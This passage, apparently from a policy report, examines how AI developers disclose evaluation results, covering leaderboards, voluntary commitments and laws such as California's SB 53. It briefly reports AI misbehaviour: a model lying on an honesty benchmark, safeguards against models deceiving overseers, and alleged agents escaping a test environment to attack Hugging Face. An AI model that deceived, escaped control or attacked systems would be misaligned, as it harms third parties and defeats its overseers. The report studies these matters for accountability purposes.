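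Companies also became less willing to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the team contacted submitted reports (74%), but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did (30%). Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but left the work to the index's team in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it didn't regard itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

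The index scored six companies without their help, so a company that refused to write a report could still be scored. But it published no score for Apple, Microsoft or Nvidia. A public score puts little pressure on a company that can avoid it by declining to take part, and an AI registry that graded only its users would have the same problem.

Companies that did engage could improve their scores. In 2025 the team sent all 13 companies their provisional scores and gave them a week to respond. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and the final scores were 9.7 points higher. Part of the increase must have come from companies pointing to documents the team had missed. Still, sending a developer a specific list of missing points shortly before publication seems to be one of the better ways to get information from it. The pre-filled forms in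 economics worked similarly.

#### What the index asks about evaluations

Companies mostly met only the easier requirements on evaluations. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the model's training data. Such overlap can inflate a score because the model may have seen the answers. Four companies earned the point for evaluating risks before release and publishing the results with the model, and only IBM made its risk evaluation reproducible.

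Wan and colleagues suggest that the explanation is commercial, because good capability scores help sell a model while risk results may invite lawsuits. If so, the benefit of a higher public transparency score would have to outweigh the financial cost of each disclosure, and one extra point out of 100 is unlikely to persuade a developer to publish a damaging result.

None of the 100 indicators covers whether the developer registered a plan or ran tests that it didn't report, so a developer loses no points for hiding its results on eighteen of its thirty benchmarks.

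The scores also suggest that rankings have limited influence on the largest developers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished between fourth and ninth. Wan and colleagues think such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. The top three sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask about training data and risks before signing a contract. Such customers might help an evaluation registry more than a ranking would.

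### Published findings that companies did not answer

Publicity about a dangerous flaw should put more pressure on a developer than a blank field does. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examined how companies responded to such publicity. It collected 1,120 findings about leading AI models from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the findings, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk.

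The study found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). To count, a response had to be a particular fix, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to say publicly that the finding had prompted it. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings the study could trace, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

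The definition is strict, so the 86% may include findings that companies did not ignore. A company might fix a flaw quietly, release a safer model without crediting the outsiders who found the fault, or have good reasons to dispute a finding. Every finding in the study was public, so the study has no comparison with similar findings that stayed private. The 25 cases with a response could reflect publicity, private conversations with the evaluators or work the company was already doing.

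Even so, publicity didn't get most companies to respond in a way outsiders could verify. Filling in a registry would be easier for a developer than redesigning a safeguard, since it already has the missing score. But a blank field would also embarrass the developer less, because it is much less newsworthy than a documented hazard. The Belfer Center study favours formal procedures for response and follow-up, modelled on industries such as drugs and transport, over reliance on companies' goodwill.

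### Which reporting habits have changed

The table compares these kinds of pressure across the four aspects of a developer's reporting that a registry could change. Only the transparency index measured AI developers' own disclosures.

| Pressure | Disclosing that the work exists | Writing a precise plan | Filing the result | Admitting departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder email | 11% of German entries completed, against 4% | Not tested | 24% against 14% where the law required results; no clear gain in economics | About 4 points more missing results explained |
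| Lottery | Not tested | Not tested | No clear gain | Not tested |
| Pre-filled form | Not tested | Not tested | About 6 points more, of which 2.5 were newly available | About 9 points more missing results explained |
| Public tracker of trials | Not isolated | Not tested | 50% to 84% in Europe, with other pressures | Not tested |
| Transparency index | No measure of unreported tests | Not measured | Companies published new facts, mostly on other subjects | Not measured |

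The explanations in the last column are only partly comparable to admitting departures from a plan. Economists gave them when the research team asked directly, which is easier than volunteering them in a paper. The economists were also explaining why results were missing, not why a reported analysis differed from the plan.

No one seems to have tested whether mild pressure makes developers' plans more precise, and most of the methods here come too late to do so. An email sent after a benchmark run can recover a missing score, but it can't make the developer specify its prompt in advance. To do that, the registry would have to question a vague entry while the developer was still writing it.

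## Conferences and leaderboards that can turn an AI result away

A conference or leaderboard can refuse to accept work, whereas a registry can only question a vague entry. AI has had conferences and leaderboards for years, but the conferences have mostly encouraged better reporting without requiring it. Some leaderboards let developers test privately and drop the scores they dislike, while others check every result or run the tests themselves.

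### Code sharing at NeurIPS

In 2019 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist and a policy on sharing code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes how both worked. Authors had to complete the checklist when they submitted a paper and again with the final version. They could answer yes, no or not applicable to questions such as whether they had clearly defined their error bars.

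NeurIPS had a softer policy on code, which it expected but did not require for accepted papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm. Authors could also wait to provide the code until after acceptance, when NeurIPS had already lost its strongest means of pressure, the threat of rejection.

| Conference | What it told authors about code | Papers with code at submission | Accepted papers with code in the final version |
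|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | They could submit it | Not given | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Strongly encouraged, and considered in the decision | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected, but not required | 40% | 74.4% |

Code sharing at NeurIPS therefore rose by at least 24 percentage points in a year, far more than any of the reminder emails led to. The policy may not explain the whole increase, since ICML, another large conference, reached 67% with different wording, and sharing code was becoming more common anyway. Authors from industry often left their code out at first and added it after acceptance, so companies will share more when they want to publish at a conference.

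Pineau and colleagues list the accuracy of authors' checklist answers as an open question. Among papers whose authors reported providing code at submission, at least one reviewer confirmed it for 71.5%. Some reviewers may have missed the code, so the answers for the other 28.5% were not necessarily false.

Some answers were odd, even if honest. Researchers said they had described how they ran their experiments in 89% of submissions, but said error bars did not apply to their results in 36%. Both answers must therefore apply to at least a quarter of submissions, which a stricter conference could have sent back.

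Researchers can share their code without including the experiments they left out of the paper. Pineau and colleagues had no conclusive evidence that the programme had improved paper quality.

### Reviewing plans before results

Conferences could address selective reporting more directly with registered reports, which in psychology have positive results far less often than ordinary papers. Machine-learning researchers held workshops on pre-registration in 2020 and 2021, but a workshop can set its own timetable more easily than a large conference.

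Odd Erik Gundersen, a Norwegian computer scientist, explains why registered reports are difficult for AI conferences in a column for the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Most AI conferences have one deadline and one round of review, but a registered report needs one round for the plan and another for the results. If researchers missed the second deadline, the conference would have accepted a paper with no findings. The extra round also takes time, and researchers with a new idea worry that someone else will publish it first.

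Journals don't have fixed annual deadlines, but Gundersen found that none of the 20 top-ranked AI journals offered registered reports, although 18 encouraged authors to share code and data. The column cites nothing later than 2019, so it is more useful for understanding why registered reports were slow to start than for knowing what journals offer now.

Gundersen rejects several possible reasons why AI might not need registered reports, including that AI research is mostly theoretical. An earlier survey by Gundersen and a colleague had classed 81% of papers at top AI conferences as experimental. Gundersen accepts that the format suits only experiments that test a stated hypothesis. He wants journals to adopt it but does not press conferences to do so.

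The objection that two rounds of review take too long is weaker for evaluations than for new methods, because a team testing an existing model has less reason to worry that rivals will publish the same idea first. But developers now replace their models so quickly that the model being tested could easily be replaced before the review ends.

### Settings missing from academic papers

Ordinary publication is already too slow to keep up with new models. *Frontier Lag* covers 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, nearly all published between January 2022 and April 2026. The typical paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time, and the gap was growing.

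Many of the papers also left out details that readers need to interpret the score. The audit used a language model to search the full text of about 4,800 papers, and only 18.4% stated when the researchers ran the test. Some newer models can reason at length before answering, and users can often switch this on or off. Of 524 papers on such models, 111 (21.2%) reported the setting.

The sample mixes peer-reviewed papers with unreviewed preprints, so these figures alone can't show whether journals improve reporting. *Frontier Lag* cites an indirect comparison by Ko and colleagues, who checked 159 medical papers in journals from the top tenth of their field. Of these, 50.9% gave the test date, compared with 18.4% in the broader sample. Selective journals may well demand more, but medicine also has more reporting guidelines than most fields, and the 159 papers came from an earlier period.

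Even in those journals, only 49.1% of papers gave the exact prompt and 15.1% reported how they handled randomness in the model's answers. Editors could have asked for both in one sentence. *Frontier Lag* proposes a 13-item checklist and recommends that editors and reviewers enforce it and that funders make grants conditional on the same disclosures.

### Twenty-seven private versions on Chatbot Arena

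Leaderboards matter more than journals to companies launching a model, and for several years the best known was Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

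*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests and found that some developers had tested many versions of a model privately and published only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. Meta had 43 in total when the leaderboard for image tasks is included.

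Private testing also gave developers more of the prompts that visitors typed, which they could use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. When they trained a model mostly on Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of 243 models to visitors, though it listed only 47 as retired.

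Many of the researchers on *The Leaderboard Illusion* worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself in 2025. LMArena also objected that the paper's training result came from ArenaHard, which has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, and so did not show what would happen on Arena. Singh and colleagues maintain that only some developers knew about private testing.

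### What the choice was worth

The two sides disagree most about how much a developer gains by picking its best version. Singh and colleagues estimated this with a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. One passage of their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive.

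LMArena's figure is close to what luck alone would produce. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. If Meta's 27 versions had been equally good, the highest score would have been about 13 points too high. A 13-point lead means winning only about 52% of votes, but it can still move a model up several places when scores are close.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the gap is ordinary noise because the margins of error overlap, but a developer that can withdraw the lower score benefits from that noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

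The gain can be much larger when the versions really differ. LMArena considers this acceptable because private testing helps developers find their best model. However, the version that Arena's voters like best may not be the best for other uses, or even the one the public gets. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena then added the downloadable version and promised to update its rules.

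The unpublished scores are a separate problem. In its first reply to the paper, LMArena stressed that it published only the score of the model a developer released. Willison objected that a developer could still test dozens of versions, release the one with the highest score and leave the other scores unpublished.

### What Arena changed

Since 18 September 2025, Arena has marked a score as "preliminary" if the developer tested the model anonymously before release, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The label stays until enough people have voted on the released model. If Arena pools old and new votes, another 3,000 votes would roughly halve a 13-point excess in the score.

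Arena also tightened its rules for developers that want a score before general release. The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires them to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Once Arena begins testing a public model, it will not stop the test and will publish the score.

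Singh and colleagues had asked for two stronger changes: permanent publication of every score, including those of private versions, and a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time. Arena's later rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, include neither. Developers can still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version before testing ends. The preliminary label shows that private testing took place, but not how many versions the developer tried.

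### Leaderboards that check the result

MLPerf and ARC Prize have stricter rules.

| | Arena | MLPerf | ARC Prize Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the score | Arena, from visitors' votes | The company, with review by other entrants | ARC Prize, on hidden tasks |
| Can a company drop a bad score? | Yes, for unreleased versions | Yes, until a week before publication | Not if it releases the model |
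| Penalties for breaking the rules | Removal until Arena can retest | Exclusion, public criticism, a ban on entering | Removal, public notice, exclusion from testing |

MLPerf measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models, so it is mainly a contest between hardware and software suppliers. MLCommons, the industry association that runs it, requires companies to submit their code and logs along with their scores. The other entrants review these submissions and can object to them. They can also vote, by a two-thirds majority, to exclude an entry they consider deceptive. As rivals, they have a strong incentive to look for faults and probably know enough to find them.

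This process is better at catching bad results than at revealing missing ones. Organisers circulate a summary of the results half an hour after the submission deadline, and companies can still withdraw some or all of their entries almost three weeks later. A company can therefore see how it compares with the others before deciding whether to stay in. The committee's deliberations are confidential, so outsiders can't easily learn what a company withdrew.

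MLPerf's rules also apply to companies' own websites, because MLCommons owns the name as a trademark. The *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allow a company to publish an unreviewed score if it labels the score "unverified". If MLCommons reports a violation, the company has three business days to take the material down. MLCommons can also criticise the company publicly, bar it from future rounds or permanently mark its results as non-compliant. An evaluation registry could protect a phrase such as "registered result" in the same way, though this would restrain only developers that wanted to use the phrase.

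The non-profit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks for AI. For its verified leaderboard, it chooses which models to test and runs the tests itself on hidden tasks. It publishes the score within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of finishing the test if the model is already public. A developer can't withdraw a disappointing score, though a version the developer never releases may go unreported. If someone manipulates a result, ARC Prize can remove it, announce the removal and permanently exclude those responsible.

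ARC Prize's safeguards have limits. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send the hidden tasks to the developer's servers, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges that this carries some risk. ARC Prize asks developers not to keep the data. It also accepts donations from AI companies. It discloses them and says they don't influence testing.

ARC Prize doesn't seem to follow all of its own rules. Its policy caps the cost of a test run at $10,000, but it reported that one run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $26,098. The cap may be out of date, but a gatekeeper that wants developers to explain departures from their plans should also explain why it exceeded its own limit.

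### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The same model's ARC-AGI-3 scores show the limits of a strict leaderboard's control over a developer's launch page. The benchmark tests models on unfamiliar games, and ARC Prize originally ran every model through the same simple software harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that this harness held its models back because it discarded their private reasoning after each move and eventually dropped the record of earlier moves. With two settings changed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI could publish that score on its own website without ARC Prize's approval.

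ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses when OpenAI launched it in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory. The results table on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, shows only the 99.9%, next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote says that Astra ran with OpenAI's harness, but Sol's 7.8% came from the standard one. As The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

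OpenAI also says that it reports the highest score from any level of reasoning effort, which is another way of reporting the best of several runs. This made little difference here, because Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six levels with OpenAI's harness. The harness added 37 points to the best score, so a registered plan with the benchmark and reasoning level but not the harness would have left the most important choice open.

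Readers know about the 62.7% score because ARC Prize ran the test and published the result. An ordinary voluntary registry would have depended on OpenAI to file the lower score. OpenAI also influenced ARC Prize. Within weeks of OpenAI's complaint, ARC Prize had added the kind of harness OpenAI wanted, and it now plans to report both scores.

The launch page had no editor. *Fortune* compared archived copies of the page and found that OpenAI had changed five figures after publication, according to The Next Web. Astra's reported rate of false statements on one internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the version and set-up. A specialist at another company told *Fortune* that scores often change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that developers explain any later corrections.

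### How much developers want the place

There is good evidence that developers want high scores on respected leaderboards. In November 2025, ARC Prize said organisations were keen to announce their ARC-AGI results at product launches and when raising money. OpenAI investigated a low score in detail, and its launch page for Astra quotes ARC Prize's president. Meta put 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, which strongly suggests it cared about the ranking.

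New models from most large developers also appear on Arena within days or weeks of release. That is weaker evidence, because Arena can add a public model without the developer asking. A developer may also welcome the attention, but not enough to accept stricter rules for it.

MLPerf provides better evidence of compliance. A record 27 organisations entered a round in September 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025), even though entrants must hand over their code and let competitors examine it. They have a commercial reason to enter, since customers use the results when buying AI systems, but chatbot subscribers may not ask for a verified score.

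Arena could test how much disclosure developers will accept to stay on its leaderboard. Because it ran the private tests, it already knows how many versions each developer has tried, and it could publish that number next to the score without asking developers to file anything. A developer that objected could stop testing there and publish results from other benchmarks on its own site.

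## What AI developers report under voluntary promises and under law

A developer can leave a leaderboard more easily than it can avoid the laws of California or the European Union. Until recently, the largest AI companies reported on their safety tests mainly because they had promised governments they would. Since January 2026, California has required them to publish a safety plan and follow it. The same few companies have therefore worked under both voluntary promises and law, as drug companies did when the US passed its law on trial results.

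### Eight promises to the White House

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight commitments to the White House on matters such as red-teaming, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined what the sixteen companies had published by the end of 2024. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had reported its model's limitations. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The full team settled the others.

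The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. All sixteen companies had reported what their models could do, which the researchers attributed to market forces. Less flattering information was harder to find, and even OpenAI did not earn the point for reporting limitations.

The scores are only a rough guide to honest reporting. A company earned a point by publishing a suitable document, so a developer that ran thirty benchmarks and published only its best twelve could still have earned the point for reporting capabilities. A low score didn't always mean a broken promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Companies averaged 17% for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, but a company may have good security and prefer not to describe it.

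The study has no scores from before the companies signed, so it can't show what the promises changed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish before the researchers scored them. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's business practices already suited the commitments, which would make the gap a selection effect.

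### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made more specific promises, recorded in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to the law firm Freshfields, each company promised to publish a safety framework stating the level at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The thresholds were due before a summit in France in early 2025.

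Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies that published a framework. This means 60% of the signatories had produced the main document they had promised. Of the other eight, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

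Some of the twelve were late. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI met the deadline with a draft made up mostly of placeholders and published a fuller version six months later. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter oversight. In a press release, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the original sixteen companies had not fully kept the promise.

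Outsiders could still examine the safety frameworks that the Seoul commitments produced. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

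A low score here partly reflects a high standard, since AI companies have had only a few years to develop methods that aviation developed over decades. The researchers also graded only what companies wrote, so a company with a vague framework might still test its models very carefully, though readers would have no way to know.

### Safety frameworks as advance plans

A safety framework works partly as a pre-registration. Before testing a new model, the company states which results would alarm it and how it would respond. Readers can later compare the framework with the model report. A framework differs from a pre-registration mainly in that it covers many models and seldom specifies the exact test, the settings or the number of attempts.

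The most useful frameworks for this purpose would contain measurable thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, often because they relied on words such as "severe". Many also reserved the right to decide later, with phrases such as "may consider". Anthropic, however, earned full marks for specifying how often it would test, both by time and by growth in the computing power used.

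A company can set its standards early and still leave much room for judgement. In its current framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* published in May 2026, OpenAI undertakes to compare test results with levels of performance it has set in advance, but it doesn't give those levels. The final decision also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a reader with the framework and every score still couldn't work out what OpenAI ought to conclude.

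OpenAI has good reasons to want that freedom, because a test can turn out to be faulty and a model can be dangerous despite a reassuring score. But a company can also use that freedom to dismiss a score it dislikes.

xAI set a much clearer threshold. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%. The company explained that the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. That exception was visible because xAI had published both the limit and the score. A vaguer framework would have spared it the embarrassment.

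A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. Even on a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a model whose true rate of lying was slightly above 50% could easily pass. Nothing suggests that xAI reran the test until it got 49%, but the framework would not have revealed such reruns.

#### How OpenAI reread its own rule

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, its published, voluntary safety policy. The Midas Project argued that the policy required extra safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its overseers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

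OpenAI disagreed, explaining that the policy's wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). In the safety report it released with the model, OpenAI stated that the extra safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this.

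Gallagher found the new condition on page 29 of a public report whose introduction stated that OpenAI was activating the associated safeguards. OpenAI regards the passage as a clarification, but several outside safety researchers and advocates thought the original wording was clear enough. The company could have settled the matter by amending the policy before release. The equivalent in a clinical trial would be announcing alongside the results that a registered outcome counts only for some patients.

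This case and xAI's are the best evidence that a published plan can help outsiders notice a change. In both cases, outsiders noticed the discrepancy within weeks or months and could quote the company's earlier statements. Neither company delayed its model as a result.

### Models released before their reports

Companies have also released models without the expected reports. In spring 2025, TechCrunch reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card and that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Google, which published its card about three weeks later, called the first release experimental. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. Both explanations relied on categories that the companies applied themselves.

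Google faced a similar complaint after California's law took effect. On 12 February 2026 it released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. The update scored 84.6% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its safety framework to run new evaluations when an update materially improved performance.

When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety tests, but didn't point to any published results. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, and that the public could therefore use it for seven days without being able to read its evaluations.

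Google did not confirm that inference, so its case is less certain than xAI's. If the inference is right, the delay was shorter in 2026 than in 2025, but two releases are too few to establish a trend.

### New promises in Washington and Paris

Governments still ask for voluntary commitments. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told US officials to design tests of whether advanced AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the White House announced on 3 August that it had finished designing them. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that developers can choose whether to let the government test their models before release.

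When the White House announced its voluntary AI testing framework, it did not release the framework itself, the testing metrics, or the date when companies would begin using it, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, but publishing the metrics and the criteria for passing would carry much less risk. Without them, the public can't compare a developer's reported results with what the government meant to measure.

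The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Next Web reported that six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so a later researcher would struggle to find a company in breach. The Seoul commitments had a deadline, so METR and others could count who had missed it.

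### What the laws require

Three American states and the EU now go further. The table compares what their laws require of the largest developers.

| Law | What developers publish | What they send to an authority |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Serious incidents and summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework | Serious incidents |
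| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | A safety framework | Serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | A summary of the safety framework, where needed | The full framework and a report on each model |

In California, all developers of frontier models must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. The report must appear at or before the release, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have heavier duties, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Their reports must include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators took part.

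Developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* lists its contents, including independent assessments, internal governance and plans for responding to incidents. Developers must review the framework every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. This gives readers a dated record of changes, which is one of the main benefits of a registry, although the company keeps the record itself.

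The public sees less about incidents. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. From 2027 the public will get anonymised yearly summaries, according to the security company ObjectSecurity. Legislators narrowed the reporting duty while the bill was in progress. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that some categories of incident now count only if they cause harm.

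New York and Illinois have similar requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

The EU's rules apply to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their safety framework to the EU's AI Office. They need not publish most of what they give the office. OpenAI, for example, describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of the longer framework it wrote for the code.

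None of these laws seems to require a developer to register an individual evaluation before running it. A developer can choose the tests, try each one in ten settings, leave out failed benchmarks and still meet its duty to publish results, unless its own framework rules this out or its statements become misleading. California created a registry in September 2026, but StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes it as a list of AI auditors, not of tests.

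The penalties vary widely. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion, roughly what Gallagher reports for Anthropic in early 2026, takes in that amount about every 26 minutes. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the EU can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and 3% would be $600 million for the same company.

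### Missing risk tiers at OpenAI

The Midas Project has accused OpenAI at least three times in 2026 of breaking SB 53, first in February over GPT-5.3-Codex. The later accusations are especially relevant to registries because they concern results that OpenAI planned to produce but apparently didn't publish.

OpenAI's framework of May 2026 described three "risk tiers". A model in tier 3 for cybersecurity could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI did publish ratings under its older Preparedness Framework, including the highest rating for Astra's cyberattack abilities. However, the Midas Project points out that the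 older framework does not assess loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct a model or shut it down.

OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was "confident" it had complied with the law, and the wording of its framework gives that claim some support. In the framework, OpenAI promises to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable", calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory and sets out no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of its four risk categories. It also promises to document its assessments in a model report, but does not plainly promise to include the tier. A court might still find that OpenAI had misled readers about how it would assess its models.

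The possible fine is also uncertain because, as Stelling and colleagues note, the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. If each missing tier counted separately, three releases with three tiered categories each would make nine violations and a maximum fine of $9 million. If each release counted once, the maximum would be $3 million.

Whether or not OpenAI broke the law, the case shows that an advance plan can help outsiders notice what a developer leaves out. The Midas Project noticed the missing tiers because OpenAI had named them in May. If the company had promised only to "assess serious risks", nobody could have shown that anything was missing.

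### Enforcement after the Hugging Face attack

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's Attorney General, because the law provided no systematic way to check compliance. The accusations against OpenAI have followed this pattern, with a watchdog taking them to a magazine. When Nolan asked about the first accusation, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

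California did act after AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a formal demand for information in September, and the state sued in November.

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company refused to give details of all the incidents. The complaint's opening page cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. No court has ruled on the claims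 yet.

The figure of 80 incidents became public because the Attorney General could demand answers. If it is accurate, SB 53's ordinary reporting duties had not given the public such a count, perhaps because few of the incidents caused the kind of harm that must be reported. A voluntary registry would have been even less likely to obtain it. The case can't show how well SB 53's own penalties work, and there is no public record of a fine under that law so far.

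### Thin legal documents and fading promises

Opponents of detailed rules argue that companies will respond by writing as little as they can. Anthropic's response to SB 53 provides some evidence for this. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy had linked dangerous abilities to specific safeguards and promised a pause if the company couldn't provide them. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them.

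Anthropic explains that a voluntary policy can go beyond what the law requires. Similarly, when OpenAI published its legal framework in May, it described its voluntary Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that exceed its legal duties. The stricter promises are therefore in the voluntary documents, which a court is less likely to enforce.

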